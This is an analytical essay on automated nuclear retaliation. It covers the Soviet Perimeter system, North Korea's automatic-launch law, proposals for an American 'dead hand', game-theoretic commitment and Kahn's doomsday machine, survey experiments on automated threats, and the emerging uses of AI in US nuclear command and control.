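Varfolomey Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the rocket forces, said in 1992 that Russia had a system that, once activated in a crisis, would launch all missiles automatically when triggered by light, radioactivity and pressure. Andrian Danilevich, who had advised the General Staff on strategy, said the same year that the Soviets had considered automatic triggers and rejected them as too dangerous. Viktor Surikov, who had worked at a missile research institute, said in 1993 that engineers had designed an automatic system but that Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, then a leading Soviet commander, had turned it down on the advice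 of Korobushin, who is the main witness for the existence of such a system. Vitaly Katayev, a Communist Party defence official, said that Perimeter had been operational by the early 1980s but was not completely automatic. Smith (2009), in *the dead hand*, thought the interviews left open the possibility that the system needed no human control.

Bruce Blair, the former launch officer, brought the system to public attention in 1993. The *New York Times* reported at the time that, by his account, officials would switch the system on, and it would signal the command rockets if it then detected both an attack on Moscow and a break in communications. Yarynich responded in the same newspaper with an article about the doomsday machine's "safety catch". By 2007 Blair was calling the system "semi-automatic".

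David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009) reconciles many of these accounts by describing two designs. Soviet leaders considered a fully automatic version, called Dead Hand, but dropped it and then introduced Perimeter. According to The Independent's *The Dead Hand by David E Hoffman*, "relatively junior duty officers" would decide whether to launch under Perimeter. Hoffman said in an interview that there were three officers in a globe-shaped bunker, but the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's summary of Thompson's article mentions a single man with a launch button.

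The evidence therefore favours a semi-automatic system, but the sources are not fully independent, since Hoffman and Thompson both interviewed Yarynich. Some people in the Soviet system also supported removing humans. According to Kirkus Reviews, Hoffman's book describes senior officers who worried that human operators might have pangs of conscience. Ryabikhin says designers of the Soviet early-warning system removed a visual channel that would have let an operator help evaluate an attack. The designers argued that experts had written and tested the algorithm, while an operator had less training and was subject to emotion. These attitudes make a fully automatic mode conceivable, but they do not show that anyone built one.

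It is also unclear how much the officers would protect against a mistaken launch. They would be cut off from the outside world and have little information except from the system. If they obeyed 95% of false indications (an invented figure), they would prevent only 5% of mistaken launches. They might refuse more often, as the commanders who wanted to remove them apparently feared, but that would also make retaliation after a real attack less certain.

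### Why keep it secret?

A threat can deter only an enemy who knows about it, but the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, and American officials seem to have known little about it. When Thompson described the system to James Woolsey, a former CIA director, Woolsey replied, "I hope to God the Soviets were more sensible than that", according to ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*.

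According to Thompson, the system was mainly for the Soviet leaders' own benefit. A leader who received a warning of attack could switch Perimeter on and wait, confident that retaliation would follow even if everyone in the Kremlin died. Alexander Zheleznyakov, a Soviet military veteran, told Thompson that its purpose was "to cool down all these hotheads and extremists". Yarynich made the same argument.

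In the earlier example, a single alarm in a crisis was enough to justify firing if waiting meant losing all ability to retaliate. If Perimeter preserves that ability, the threshold for launch on warning rises from 66% to 99%. The same alarm no longer meets it, so the leader should wait for the radars.

No public record shows a Soviet leader relying on Perimeter in this way. Blair's evidence that launch on warning became central to Soviet strategy suggests that Perimeter did not replace it. The argument also assumes that leaders would care a great deal about retaliating after their own deaths and would trust a secret machine that had never operated in a war.

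The secrecy also has simpler explanations. Publicity would have encouraged the United States to look for the bunker, the command rockets and their communication links, and to target them. Soviet officials also kept most details of their nuclear forces secret out of habit. These motives could easily have existed alongside the one Thompson describes. Whatever the motive, secrecy was dangerous, because an American planner who did not know about Perimeter might have thought decapitation would work, and attacked.

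Russia has since acknowledged the system. In 2011 Sergei Karakayev, commander of the rocket forces, said it was still on combat duty. Thompson had told ABC in 2009 that it was on a lower level of alert. Ryabikhin calls its characteristics and capabilities unknown, and says that claims about artificial intelligence in its software are unconfirmed. Another article in the online magazine War on the Rocks attributes such claims to media reports. In 2025, former president Dmitry Medvedev referred to Dead Hand during an online quarrel with President Trump, who said he was moving two nuclear submarines in response. The exchange shows that the name is still useful as a threat, but it gives no information about how the system works.

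### North Korea's public promise

North Korea made its arrangements public in a law of September 2022. The law gives the leader all decisive powers over nuclear weapons. But if an attack by hostile forces endangers the command system, then in the words of the official English text, a nuclear strike "shall be launched automatically and immediately" under a plan decided in advance. The targets include the enemy's command.

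"Automatically" in the law could mean that a machine fires the weapons, but it could equally describe standing orders to officers, like the American instructions before 1968. North Korea has not revealed who would carry out the plan or how they would know that the condition had been met.

The trigger is wider than Perimeter's, at least on paper, because the law requires neither a nuclear explosion nor the leader's death. A conventional missile strike, or perhaps a cyber attack on the command system, could be enough. This makes "left of launch" operations more dangerous, since an attack meant to prevent a nuclear launch might trigger one. But a small state with few weapons and one dominant leader has good reason to fear decapitation, and a vague public warning may deter it for less money than an elaborate backup system would.

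### A case for an American dead hand

Lowther and McGiffin (2019), two American specialists in deterrence, proposed in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* that the United States consider an automated response of its own. They argued that new weapons were shrinking the time to detect an attack, choose a response and send the order. Stealthy cruise missiles might avoid detection, and a hypersonic cruise missile might arrive six minutes after launch. The president might be dead or out of contact before an ordinary decision was possible.

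Lowther and McGiffin compared three alternatives to an automated response. The United States could build forces able to survive a surprise attack, such as by putting land-based missiles on roads and railways, but it would have to accept many deaths and perhaps the loss of its leaders. It could attack first when intelligence suggested that an enemy was preparing to strike. Or it could place nuclear missiles close to its adversaries, cutting their decision time too, in the hope of forcing them into arms control. The second and third options would both increase the danger of pre-emption, so an automated response is less extreme by comparison than it sounds. Lowther and McGiffin did not insist on an automated response, and said they mainly wanted people to confront the loss of decision time.

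About five years later they developed the case further in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published in War on the Rocks. Presidents do not take part in the command system's regular exercises, so they would face the decision for the first time in a real attack. Under the proposal, a new president would work through a range of attack scenarios with advisers in peacetime and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would speed up the analysis of warning data and show the president the previously chosen response that best fitted the attack. In automatic mode, it would match the attack to the closest scenario and authorise the chosen response itself. The president could switch to automatic mode in a crisis and tell the adversary that it was on.

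The proposal's most persuasive feature is that the president makes the decision in peacetime. A choice made over several days with full advice may be wiser than one made in six minutes by a frightened person on the way to a bunker. It might also reflect the president's wishes better than a decision by an officer who happened to survive. An adversary who believed the system would work would gain much less from killing the president. Manual mode keeps some of these benefits without giving up control, and the peacetime exercise needs no AI.

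Lowther and McGiffin say their design would not give AI decision-making authority. But in automatic mode the software would have to judge whether an attack was real and which hypothetical scenario it resembled most. The president would have chosen the response to that scenario in advance.

| Arrangement | What sets it off | Who makes the last decision |
|---|---|---|
| American predelegation | An emergency that fits the instructions | A senior commander |
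| British letters | Checks that suggest the government is gone | The submarine's commander, following the letter |
| Perimeter, in Yarynich's account | Activation, a nuclear explosion and dead communication links | Duty officers in a bunker |
| North Korea's law | An attack that endangers the command system | Not disclosed |
| American proposal, automatic mode | Activation and detection of incoming weapons | Nobody, once the system is on |

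The American version would therefore lack two of Perimeter's reported safeguards. It could act on sensor warnings before any explosion, and no officer would have to approve the launch.

### Submarines, successors and bad data

The analyst Luke O'Brien replied within a month, in *Whither Skynet?* (2019), that the new Russian weapons had not changed the strategic balance. He pointed out that a hypersonic glide vehicle is slower than an ordinary missile over a long distance, so it gives leaders more time. The nuclear-powered torpedo Poseidon could destroy a port, but not the command headquarters in inland Nebraska. Cruise missiles launched from submarines near the coast could threaten Washington, but they have been able to do so for decades. Above all, the United States always has missile submarines at sea, and these would survive an attack on its cities and bases.

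Submarines protect the weapons better than they protect the ability to order their use. But because submarines can stay hidden, retaliation can wait until a successor takes office and a relay aircraft or another surviving transmitter makes contact. Killing the president in the first six minutes would therefore not be enough to prevent retaliation. An enemy would have to cut every communication route to the submarines and keep them all closed for weeks. O'Brien suggested giving submarine commanders letters of last resort, adding mobile command posts, and restoring mid-air refuelling to the president's aircraft.

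If retaliation can wait, making it immediate gains little, and a mistake would be irreversible. The Independent notes that nobody could recall Perimeter's command rockets. The same would be true of ordinary missiles launched by an American system. A person can also make the wrong decision, but one who has weeks to decide has time to check it.

O'Brien doubted that software could cope with a real war. An enemy would feed false data to American sensors before a conflict and attack the sensors and communication links once it began. Lowther and McGiffin had mentioned a program that beat the world's best players at Go, but in Go both players can see every piece on the board. Their later article proposed a safeguard in which several algorithms of different designs would have to agree before passing on an assessment, and people would settle any disagreement. As with paired warning sensors, this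 would help little if every program received the same false data. If the people were dead, a disagreement could also stop the system from acting after the leadership was lost.

### Why Russia may need it more

These objections apply less strongly to Russia. Its deterrent relies mainly on land-based rocket forces, whereas the United States relies heavily on submarines that are hard to find. American submarines can fire at Moscow from close range, and Russia's early-warning satellites have been unreliable. According to Ryabikhin, Russia had three at the end of 2014, but one had malfunctioned and the other two could watch for only a few hours a day. Russia has since invested in replacements. Its leaders have had more reason than American leaders to fear that an attack could kill them before they could respond, and that a successor would be too late to retaliate.

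Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, likewise expect automated launch to tempt states that fear decapitation, as the Soviet Union did. They recommend stronger second-strike forces to reduce that temptation. Mobile missiles and quieter submarines would help Russia's weapons survive, but would not protect the three people in Moscow who hold the nuclear briefcases. Unless someone outside the capital could take over their authority, Russia would still have a motive to keep Perimeter.

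## Handing the launch decision to a machine as a form of commitment

Soviet engineers built Perimeter for a war in which the country's leaders were already dead. A living leader might want such a machine to make a nuclear threat more believable. If a computer will carry out the threat, an opponent cannot hope that the leader will back out at the last moment. Political scientists use the term *commitment* for a step that removes or penalises one's own later options so that others believe a threat or promise.

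### Chicken

Two drivers race toward each other on a narrow road, and the first to swerve loses face. If neither swerves, both die. *Game of Chicken*, an entry in an online dictionary of game theory, gives these payoffs, with the first driver's listed first:

| | Second driver stays | Second driver swerves |
|---|---|---|
| First driver stays | −100, −100 | 1, −1 |
| First driver swerves | −1, 1 | 0, 0 |

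Each driver wants to do the opposite of what the other does, according to a Stanford University page on the game. Against a driver who will swerve, staying earns 1 instead of 0. Against a driver who will stay, swerving loses 1 instead of 100. The game therefore has two stable outcomes in which one driver stays and the other swerves, and each driver prefers the one in which the other swerves. In a third stable outcome, each driver chooses at random and stays one time in 100. Staying and swerving then both give an average payoff of −0.01, and the drivers crash once in 10,000 meetings.

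A driver should therefore swerve if the other is more than 1% likely to stay. Suppose the first driver pulls off the steering wheel and throws it out of the window in full view of the second. The first driver would still hate to crash but can no longer swerve. Giving up that option lets the first driver win, because the second must now choose between losing 100 and losing 1, and so swerves.

This works only if one driver does it, because if both throw out their wheels at the same moment, they crash. A driver who throws out the wheel gains 1 if the other keeps theirs and loses 100 if both throw them out, so deciding whether to commit is itself a game of chicken, played a little earlier. The driver who commits first has the advantage if the other sees it.

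### From the steering wheel to the launch system

Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, apply this argument to nuclear threats. A leader can make a threat more believable by putting forces on high alert, publicly staking their reputation on it, or predelegating launch authority to officers. But someone still has to choose to fire, which would be irrational against an opponent that can retaliate. A computer does not take those consequences into account unless it is programmed to. Schwartz and Horowitz quote the political scientist Dan Reiter: "a computer is untroubled if an action is genocidal or suicidal". In the earlier formula for retaliation, automation is an attempt to push w, the chance that someone gives the order, close to 1.

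To work like the discarded steering wheel, an automated launch system has to meet three conditions:

1. The rival knows about the system and what would set it off.
2. The rival believes that it exists, is switched on and would work.
3. The rival thinks that its owner could not switch it off in time.

Perimeter failed the first condition for years because Soviet leaders kept it secret. In the 1964 film *Dr. Strangelove*, Moscow has likewise built its machine but not yet announced it when American bombers set out. North Korea has published its law but not revealed who or what would fire. Under Lowther and McGiffin's proposal, a president would tell the adversary that automatic mode was on, but could presumably turn it off again.

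The first condition favours fixed rules over machine learning. A government can tell a rival that five nuclear explosions on its soil will trigger a launch. It could not explain as clearly what would make a learned model detect an attack, so the rival might trigger a launch by accident. But a clear rule also shows the rival how far it can safely go. If the trigger is an air strike, the rival can send ground troops instead.

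A commitment that meets all three conditions may still be too strong. In the earlier example of Schelling's calculation, a threat of certain war was worth far less to the threatener than one carrying a 5% risk, because one threat in ten failed. A machine that always fires when its condition is met amounts to a threat of certain war. With war counted as a loss of 99, such a threat is worth making only if it fails less than once in 100 times. The owner could instead program the machine to fire with a probability of 5%, much like Schelling's box with a roulette wheel, but the rival would then have to believe in both the machine and its odds.

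### The off switch

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an automated system falsely detects the rival crossing the line about once in 100 years. Without an override, each error would cause a nuclear launch. A well-informed leader who could cancel launches might catch nine errors in ten, which would cut the risk of a mistaken launch from about 1% to 0.1% a year.

But the leader can also use the override when the rival really has crossed the line. The leader then faces the same choice as in the victim's last move, where firing meant a loss of 600 and holding fire a loss of 500, and does better by cancelling. If the rival expects the leader to cancel nine real launches in ten, it puts the chance of punishment at 10%. The leader can promise to use the override only for errors, but this promise is no easier to believe than the original threat.

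| Design (invented numbers) | Mistaken launches a year | Chance of launch after a real violation |
|---|---|---|
| No override | 1% | 100% |
| Leader can cancel at any time | 0.1% | 10% |
| Leader can cancel only in the first minute | 0.7% | 70% |
| Officer can cancel, with orders to stop only errors | 0.2% | 90% |

A time limit only trades one risk for the other, because the leader in the third row cancels 30% of launches whether or not they are mistaken. The officer does better because he treats errors and real violations differently. To do this, he must let a real launch go ahead, so the threat depends on a person's willingness to start a nuclear war, as it does under predelegation. He also needs evidence that the machine lacks, but if he had a reliable independent way to recognise errors, the designers could have connected it to the machine. An officer is still useful for errors that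 nobody foresaw, such as the faulty chip of 1980.

A state that hands the launch decision to a machine would do best to keep a secret override, because it could then stop a mistaken launch while its rival believed that nobody could. Rivals can work this out too, and may assume that every such system has a secret override.

### Kahn's doomsday machine

Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at RAND, described an extreme form of automatic retaliation in his book *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). Air Force Magazine printed an excerpt as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014). Kahn imagined that for $10 billion the United States could build a device able to destroy all human life. It might sit thousands of feet underground, connected to a computer and to hundreds of sensors around the country. If five nuclear bombs exploded over the United States, the computer would set it off. According to the magazine's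 introduction, Kahn invented the machine to dramatise the flaws in the then-orthodox view that any nuclear war would be all-out and unstoppable.

Kahn thought a doomsday machine looked like the ideal way to deter a direct attack, leaving aside coding errors, which he called "an important technical consideration". He then imagined using it to deter lesser aggression. The United States would give the computer detailed information about world affairs and publish a list of acts forbidden to the Soviet Union. If the Soviet Union committed any of them, the machine would destroy the world. But the Soviet Union would hurry to build its own machine and publish its own code. The two codes would almost certainly conflict, since the first paragraph of each would probably forbid the other side from building a doomsday machine. Both sides would be like drivers in a game of chicken who had thrown away their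 steering wheels. If they kept to their codes, finishing the second machine could set off the first.

According to John Wohlstetter (2010) in *Herman Kahn*, a compendium of Kahn's writing on nuclear strategy, Kahn had six tests for a deterrent: it should be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, not prone to accidents, and controllable. The doomsday machine easily passes the first three. It might count as cheap if, as Kahn imagined, its owner could "relax forever" about defence. With perfect code it might avoid accidents, but it fails the test of control. Nothing could pass all six tests completely, because nobody can control an inexorable response. The override dilemma is this conflict between inexorability and control.

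Kahn called the machine "totally unsatisfactory" even though it made deterrence as likely as possible to work, because one must also consider what happens if deterrence fails. That failure "kills too many people and kills them too automatically". The magazine cut a clause, included in Quotewise's page of quotations *Herman Kahn*, in which he grants that the machine also minimises accidents and miscalculations. His objection therefore did not depend on the technology being unreliable. Putting leaders in control of the machine would not have helped enough either, because a few individuals would then hold the power of life and death over the whole world.

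He also thought many people would find building such a machine more provocative than anything short of an attack, and some would find it worse than an attack. He wrote that most decision-makers would rather make concessions to the point of surrender, or accept a large risk of surprise attack, than build one. He had once been wary of discussing the idea in case "some colonel" turned it into an official requirement, but everyone he spoke to rejected it.

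Kahn thought neither superpower would build the machine, mainly because both were fairly satisfied with the status quo. That reason is less reassuring about other states. The compendium includes his warning that a country might one day have advanced weapons and be "desperate or ambitious enough to gamble all".

An automated launch system that fires ordinary missiles is closer to another of Herman Kahn's inventions, the Homicide Pact Machine, which would guarantee that two countries at war destroyed each other but would spare the rest of the world. Kahn thought it had many of the same drawbacks in a less extreme form. Its major advantage was that people would not be killed by their own equipment, and he observed that officials "prefer being killed by the other side". He considered the idea dangerous because some people no longer found it bizarre.

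### Fewer attacks, more accidents

Kahn sometimes asked people to choose between two nuclear forces. One was invulnerable but carried a 1% risk of accidental war, and the other was safe from accidents but vulnerable to a clever attack. Most chose the second, according to John Wohlstetter. The better choice depends on how likely the clever attack is.

Let A₀ be the yearly chance of a deliberate nuclear attack without automation, A₁ the chance with it, and E the yearly chance that the machine fires by mistake. If the two disasters are equally bad, automation lowers the total risk only when

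$$A_0 - A_1 > E$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that automation cuts the chance of an attack from 0.2% to 0.1% a year. If the machine has a 0.05% chance a year of firing by mistake, the total risk drops to 0.15% and automation is worth having. If the chance of a mistaken launch is 0.1%, automation makes no difference, and if it is higher, automation does harm.

Now a rival installs an equally reliable machine, which adds another 0.05%. If this does not reduce deliberate attacks further, the total is back to 0.2%. But the machines can also react to each other. Suppose each has a 1% chance per year of an error that visibly readies missiles without launching them. If one time in ten the other machine wrongly classifies this as an attack and fires, each machine adds another 0.1%.

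| Arrangement | Deliberate attack | False launch | Total per year | Over 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No automation | 0.2% | 0% | 0.2% | 10% |
| One automated state | 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.15% | 7% |
| Two automated states | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 10% |
| Two automated states that react to each other's errors | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.4% | 18% |

Even if the two machines prevented every deliberate attack, the total in the last row would be 0.3%, higher than with no automation. Each government might still have been right that its own machine, considered alone, made it safer.

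A second machine also makes a false launch harder to contain. If one missile arrives by mistake, a leader might wait, call the other capital and accept an explanation, but a machine would fire back. Schwartz and Horowitz cite the "flash crash" of 2010 as an example of how fast automated systems can do damage. Automated trading wiped about a trillion dollars off the American stock market within minutes, though the market recovered in a way that a bombed city would not.

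A limit of 0.1% a year allows one mistaken launch in a thousand years. With the hypothetical sensors from the earlier discussion of false alarms, a machine that fired on any single alarm would launch by mistake about once in 11 years. If it needed alarms from two sensors, and one false alarm in ten affected both, it would launch by mistake about once in 114 years, which is still about nine times the limit. If the state switched the machine on only in crises, for two weeks a year, the risk would fall to about 0.03% a year, and the machine would still cover the period when an attack is most likely. But false alarms are probably more common in a crisis, when both sides are moving forces and may be interfering with each other's sensors.

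The two disasters may also not be equally bad. Suppose that an attack causes 100 units of damage without automation, because the victim's leaders might decide not to retaliate, and 150 with it, because the machine destroys the attacker as well. Halving the chance of attack then reduces the expected loss only from 0.2 to 0.15 units a year. If a false launch also causes 150 units of damage, the machine does more harm than good if it fires by mistake more than once in 3,000 years on average. This example illustrates Kahn's point about failure. Leaders who give no weight to the attacker's population would not count the extra 50 units.

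Automation can only prevent attacks that would otherwise happen. If a state's submarines already keep the chance of an attack at 0.02% a year, a machine that fires by mistake more than once in 5,000 years makes things worse, even if it deters every attack. A state that fears losing its whole force has more to gain from automation.

None of these probabilities is known, and a government could easily persuade itself that its machine was reliable enough. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* proposes that beliefs about technological progress, as well as the progress itself, affect the risks states will take in bringing AI into the nuclear domain. The machine might also make an attack more likely. Kahn warned against making an enemy so anxious that it concludes "better a fearful end than an endless fear", and a rival threatened by a machine it considers unreliable might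 attack to destroy the machine.

### Testing automated threats on voters and MPs

There is no historical record of automated nuclear threats in crises, so Schwartz and Horowitz studied them through three survey experiments in the United Kingdom, with hypotheses registered in advance. In the scenario, set in 2030, the war in Ukraine ended in 2025, Vladimir Putin still leads Russia, and Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at military or civilian targets in the UK and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia.

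Respondents in the first study read one of two main versions. In the human-controlled version, Putin would make the final decision, and British and American intelligence agencies confirmed that he had given the order to his military. In the automated version, Putin announced that Russia's AI systems would automatically launch a weapon if Russian early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. A computer would make the final decision, and the agencies confirmed that the system was on. All respondents first read a vaguer threat, which was less credible and less effective than the explicit ones.

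The researchers then asked for the percentage chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, and whether the UK should join in crossing it.

| | 800 citizens, September 2023 | About 1,060 citizens, February 2024 | 117 MPs, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 12.3 points higher with automation | Higher | No significant difference, about 39% in both versions |
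| Support for crossing the line | Lower | Lower, but not significantly | About 9 points lower |
| Perceived chance of accidental use if NATO does not cross it | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

In the first study, 20% of respondents who read the automated version strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 10.9% who read the other version. Automation did not significantly change how threatening respondents found Russia, or their support for military spending or nuclear disarmament. This may be because any explicit nuclear threat had already pushed those answers close to their limits. Between 42% and 47% of respondents still supported crossing the line.

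The second study tested whether the result depended on strong wording. The researchers removed the sentence stating that a computer would make the final decision, and the matching sentence about Putin, because a real system might well have an override. The public still found the automated threat more credible. This is only weak evidence that a government could keep an override and still make a believable threat, because the text did not mention an override and many respondents may have assumed there was none. In an article for War on the Rocks, Schwartz and Horowitz put the public's rise in belief at over 13 points, with a sample of over 1,000 citizens. That sample size matches the second study's, so the rise seems to have been about as large as in the first.

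The results on accidents complicate the case for automation. A threat gives its target a reason to comply only if defiance is more dangerous than compliance. In the first study, automation raised the perceived chance of nuclear use by about 12 points if NATO crossed the line, and by about 13 points if it did not. The gap between the two risks barely changed, so a calculating target would have had no more reason to back down than before. Respondents still backed down somewhat more. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of an accident might encourage backing down. That makes sense if giving in would end the crisis and lead Russia to switch off the machine, but the threat included no such promise.

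The MPs' responses are harder to interpret. They were about nine points less willing to cross the line when the threat was automated, although they thought Russia was equally likely to use nuclear weapons in either case. The paper suggests that they may have been less sure of their estimate for the automated version, since the technology is new and nobody can bargain with a computer. For someone who weighs only average losses, however, an uncertain estimate of 39% is no worse than a firm one, so this explanation requires that MPs dislike uncertain odds in themselves, as many people do. Another possible explanation is that MPs thought they could more easily justify backing down to voters by pointing to an unprecedented machine. In that case, the automated threat worked mostly by giving politicians an excuse rather than through commitment.

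The result for MPs also depends on few people, since a nine-point difference among 117 MPs is a net change of only ten or eleven. The p-value was about 0.02, so a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in 50 if automation had no effect. Because the researchers compared three outcomes, the chance that at least one would look this strong by luck is closer to one in 17. Each MP read both versions in random order, which makes small differences easier to detect but may also have shown them what the researchers were testing. Earlier work suggests that knowing a study's purpose seldom distorts results much.

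All three studies asked people how they would react to a hypothetical threat. A real cabinet would argue for days, consult its military and allies, and have intelligence about what Russia was doing. The average MP is not a nuclear expert, and the scenario involves only one threatening state and one target. Some features of the scenario probably made the threat less effective, such as NATO's duty to defend Estonia, Britain's own nuclear weapons, and Russia's record of threats it did not carry out. Others may have made it more effective, including Perimeter's history and Russia's willingness to accept huge losses in Ukraine.

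The experiments are fairly good evidence that the British public finds an automated threat more believable, but weaker evidence that such a threat would change what a government does. The MPs' beliefs did not change, and the paper concludes from this that the incentive to automate is "somewhat limited". Most importantly, respondents read that intelligence agencies had confirmed the machine existed, so they did not have to judge that for themselves.

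### Could a state prove that its machine is real?

A leader who claims to have an automated launch system might be bluffing. A successful bluff would be better for the state than a real system, because it would provide some of the coercive benefit without any risk of a false launch. Rivals know this, and they also know that leaders hate to give up control over important decisions.

As an invented example, suppose a rival initially thinks there is a 5% chance that a state has built such a machine, and that any state with one announces it. If half of the states without a machine would also claim to have one, an announcement raises the rival's estimate to only about 10%. If only one in 20 would, it raises the estimate to 51%. An announcement is therefore informative only if false claims are rare or damaging to the states that make them.

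A rival may back down even if it sees only a 10% chance that the system exists. If it would lose 1,000 in a war and 50 by backing down, it should back down whenever it puts that chance above 5%. If backing down would mean a loss of 200, because the dispute is over an ally and not a remote island, the threshold rises to 20%. Schwartz and Horowitz likewise argue that a claim can work even if the rival isn't certain it is true, but their experiments did not vary how sure respondents were that the system existed.

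Schwartz and Horowitz list several things that would make a state's claim to have automated its launch decision easier to believe. Recent progress in AI makes it technically plausible. A state that is losing a war has more reason to take the risk, as does an autocrat who is known not to trust the military. Private messages to the target can help, and so can a public announcement, which puts the leader's reputation at stake. A state caught bluffing would find it harder to get its next claim believed. But a leader who expects to lose power or the war if the threat fails may care little about being believed next time.

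A demonstration would be stronger evidence. A state could let foreign satellites watch while a simulated attack triggered the automatic launch of a missile without a warhead. This would show that the machine can launch missiles, though observers could not rule out that an officer had pressed a button. The test also would not show that the machine was switched on during a crisis a month later.

Publishing the source code would show a rival the trigger and any override written into the program. But the rival could not tell whether the launch computers were running the same code. It could also search the code for weaknesses, which is why Schwartz and Horowitz think states are highly unlikely to share it. The Soviet Union had a similar reason to keep Perimeter secret.

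The hardest thing to prove is that the system has no override. A driver in a game of chicken can throw a steering wheel out of the window and have a spare under the seat. Inspectors who examined every computer in the network could still miss a switch on a power cable, or a standing order telling crews to disconnect the missiles if the president telephones. A rival would have good reason to suspect such a safeguard, because the system's owner has good reason to keep one.

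The rival's own spies and intercepted messages are perhaps the best evidence that the machine exists, because that evidence does not come from the state making the threat. But a state could let some secrets leak to make its threat believable, even if it was bluffing. In the experiment, the text told MPs that their own country's intelligence had confirmed that the machine existed, and they still did not think Russia any more likely to fire.

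Some governments might prefer to hint at a machine without announcing one. This would spare them some damage to their reputation but leave rivals unsure which acts to avoid. Widespread bluffing would also make real machines more dangerous, since rivals would learn to ignore the claims. If each claim has a 10% chance of being true, a government that defies ten states making such claims has a 65% chance of defying at least one with a working machine.

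## Where AI is entering nuclear command systems

The public record of AI in nuclear command would do little to help a rival judge whether a claimed automated launch system is real or a bluff. American officials describe using AI for tasks around the launch decision, such as sorting sensor data, predicting faults and drafting plans, but much of this is still only what they intend to do.

### The jobs AI could do

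| Function | What goes in | What comes out | Who acts on it | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor processing | Infrared images and radar echoes | Missile tracks and alerts | Warning crews | Fixed rules in use; AI tested for missile defence |
| Intelligence fusion | Feeds from radars, satellites and reports | One picture of the situation | Analysts and NORAD operators | In use at NORAD; role in judging a nuclear attack unclear |
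| Message routing | An order and the state of each link | A path to the forces | The network, then the crews | An officer's proposal |
| Network defence | Network traffic and past attacks | Warnings and blocked connections | Security staff or the software | Some progress, no named system |
| Maintenance | Fault records and sensor readings | Forecasts of failures | Technicians | General reports of use; a plan for Minuteman III |
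| Strike planning | Targets, forces, weather and defences | Draft plans | STRATCOM planners | A conventional test; logistics tools in use |
| Advice | Warnings, plans and predicted reactions | A summary and a set of options | Advisers and the president | In development in 2024; no public sign of use |

According to Mishra and Reiner's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (2025), early-warning programs rely on fixed rules. In *On the Precipice* (2026), the space-policy scholar Hays reports that the Missile Defense Agency has experimented with using AI to pick out missile trajectories in cluttered surroundings. This experiment does not show that a machine-learning model helps decide whether to tell the president of an attack.

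The best-documented system for intelligence fusion is NORAD's Pathfinder, which combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors. The data used to be in separate systems, so no operator saw all of it. Mishra and Reiner place Pathfinder within nuclear early warning, but they do not say how much weight officers give it when they assess a missile attack. They also describe image recognition that tracks mobile launchers and language software that searches diplomatic messages for signs of rising tension, but they do not name a system that does either.

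Major General Ty Neuman of Air Force Global Strike Command wants AI to choose the fastest and safest path for an order. According to TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal* (2025), he told a panel that year that signals would travel in a hundred directions and a human operator could not tell which paths an enemy had compromised. He also wanted a human in the loop to make sure the data were right, but an operator who cannot tell which paths are safe would struggle to check the software's choice. A bad route could delay or expose an order, but the crews' authentication codes should stop an enemy from forging one. Hays worries more that automatic rerouting could leave out key decision-makers and so shift authority to whoever remains connected.

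The case for automation is stronger in network defence because an intruder's software can move faster than a security team. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, is developing programs that would defend military networks by themselves. When such a program makes a mistake, it usually blocks a connection that staff can restore, though losing a link during an attack could be serious. Hays's highest risk class includes a program that detects faked signals and can trigger retaliation automatically.

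Maintenance carries the least risk because a technician can inspect a part before replacing it. According to TechRadar's *Why the US Air Force wants AI*, the Air Force wants a single AI interface for about 60 disconnected data systems on the Minuteman III, and some of the missiles may have to stay in service until they are 80 years old. Outside the command system, the agency that maintains the warheads uses AI to model how they age. A poorly secured model could still leak weapons data, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons*.

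In DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands generating war plans faster and sooner with AI* (2026), Admiral Richard Correll, the head of STRATCOM, and General Randall Reed, who runs military transport, described how their commands use AI. The uses were mostly in logistics, and their statements do not show that AI selects nuclear targets. DefenseScoop reported that Reed's staff use AI to predict weather and sea conditions and to offer Correll transport options sooner, which lets him develop his own plans faster. Correll said STRATCOM would be very deliberate about technology for its nuclear forces.

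In an Air Force experiment with conventional attack plans, AI worked about 400 times faster than human staff, but not all its plans were viable, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). Checking the plans greatly reduces that speedup. Suppose, hypothetically, that staff need two hours to write a plan and the program needs 18 seconds. If officers then take 20 minutes to check the program's plan, the whole process is only about six times faster, and they could get close to 400 only by skipping the check.

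### What American officers have asked for

General Anthony Cotton, Correll's predecessor at STRATCOM, said in 2024 that he wanted to return with options in "a couple of minutes" instead of a couple of hours if a president asked for something outside the prepared plans. He also wanted AI to process surveillance data and track the status of his forces. He promised that STRATCOM would never have a WOPR, the computer that nearly starts a nuclear war in the 1983 film *WarGames*. On the 2025 panel, Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara said that the president would always decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

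Official language about AI has changed quickly. Mishra and Reiner note that the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review did not mention AI, but in 2025 Cotton told Congress that STRATCOM "will use" it to enable and accelerate human decisions. They see this as a sign of growing momentum. Hays adds that the United States has made no explicit policy decision to put AI into the critical decision points of nuclear command.

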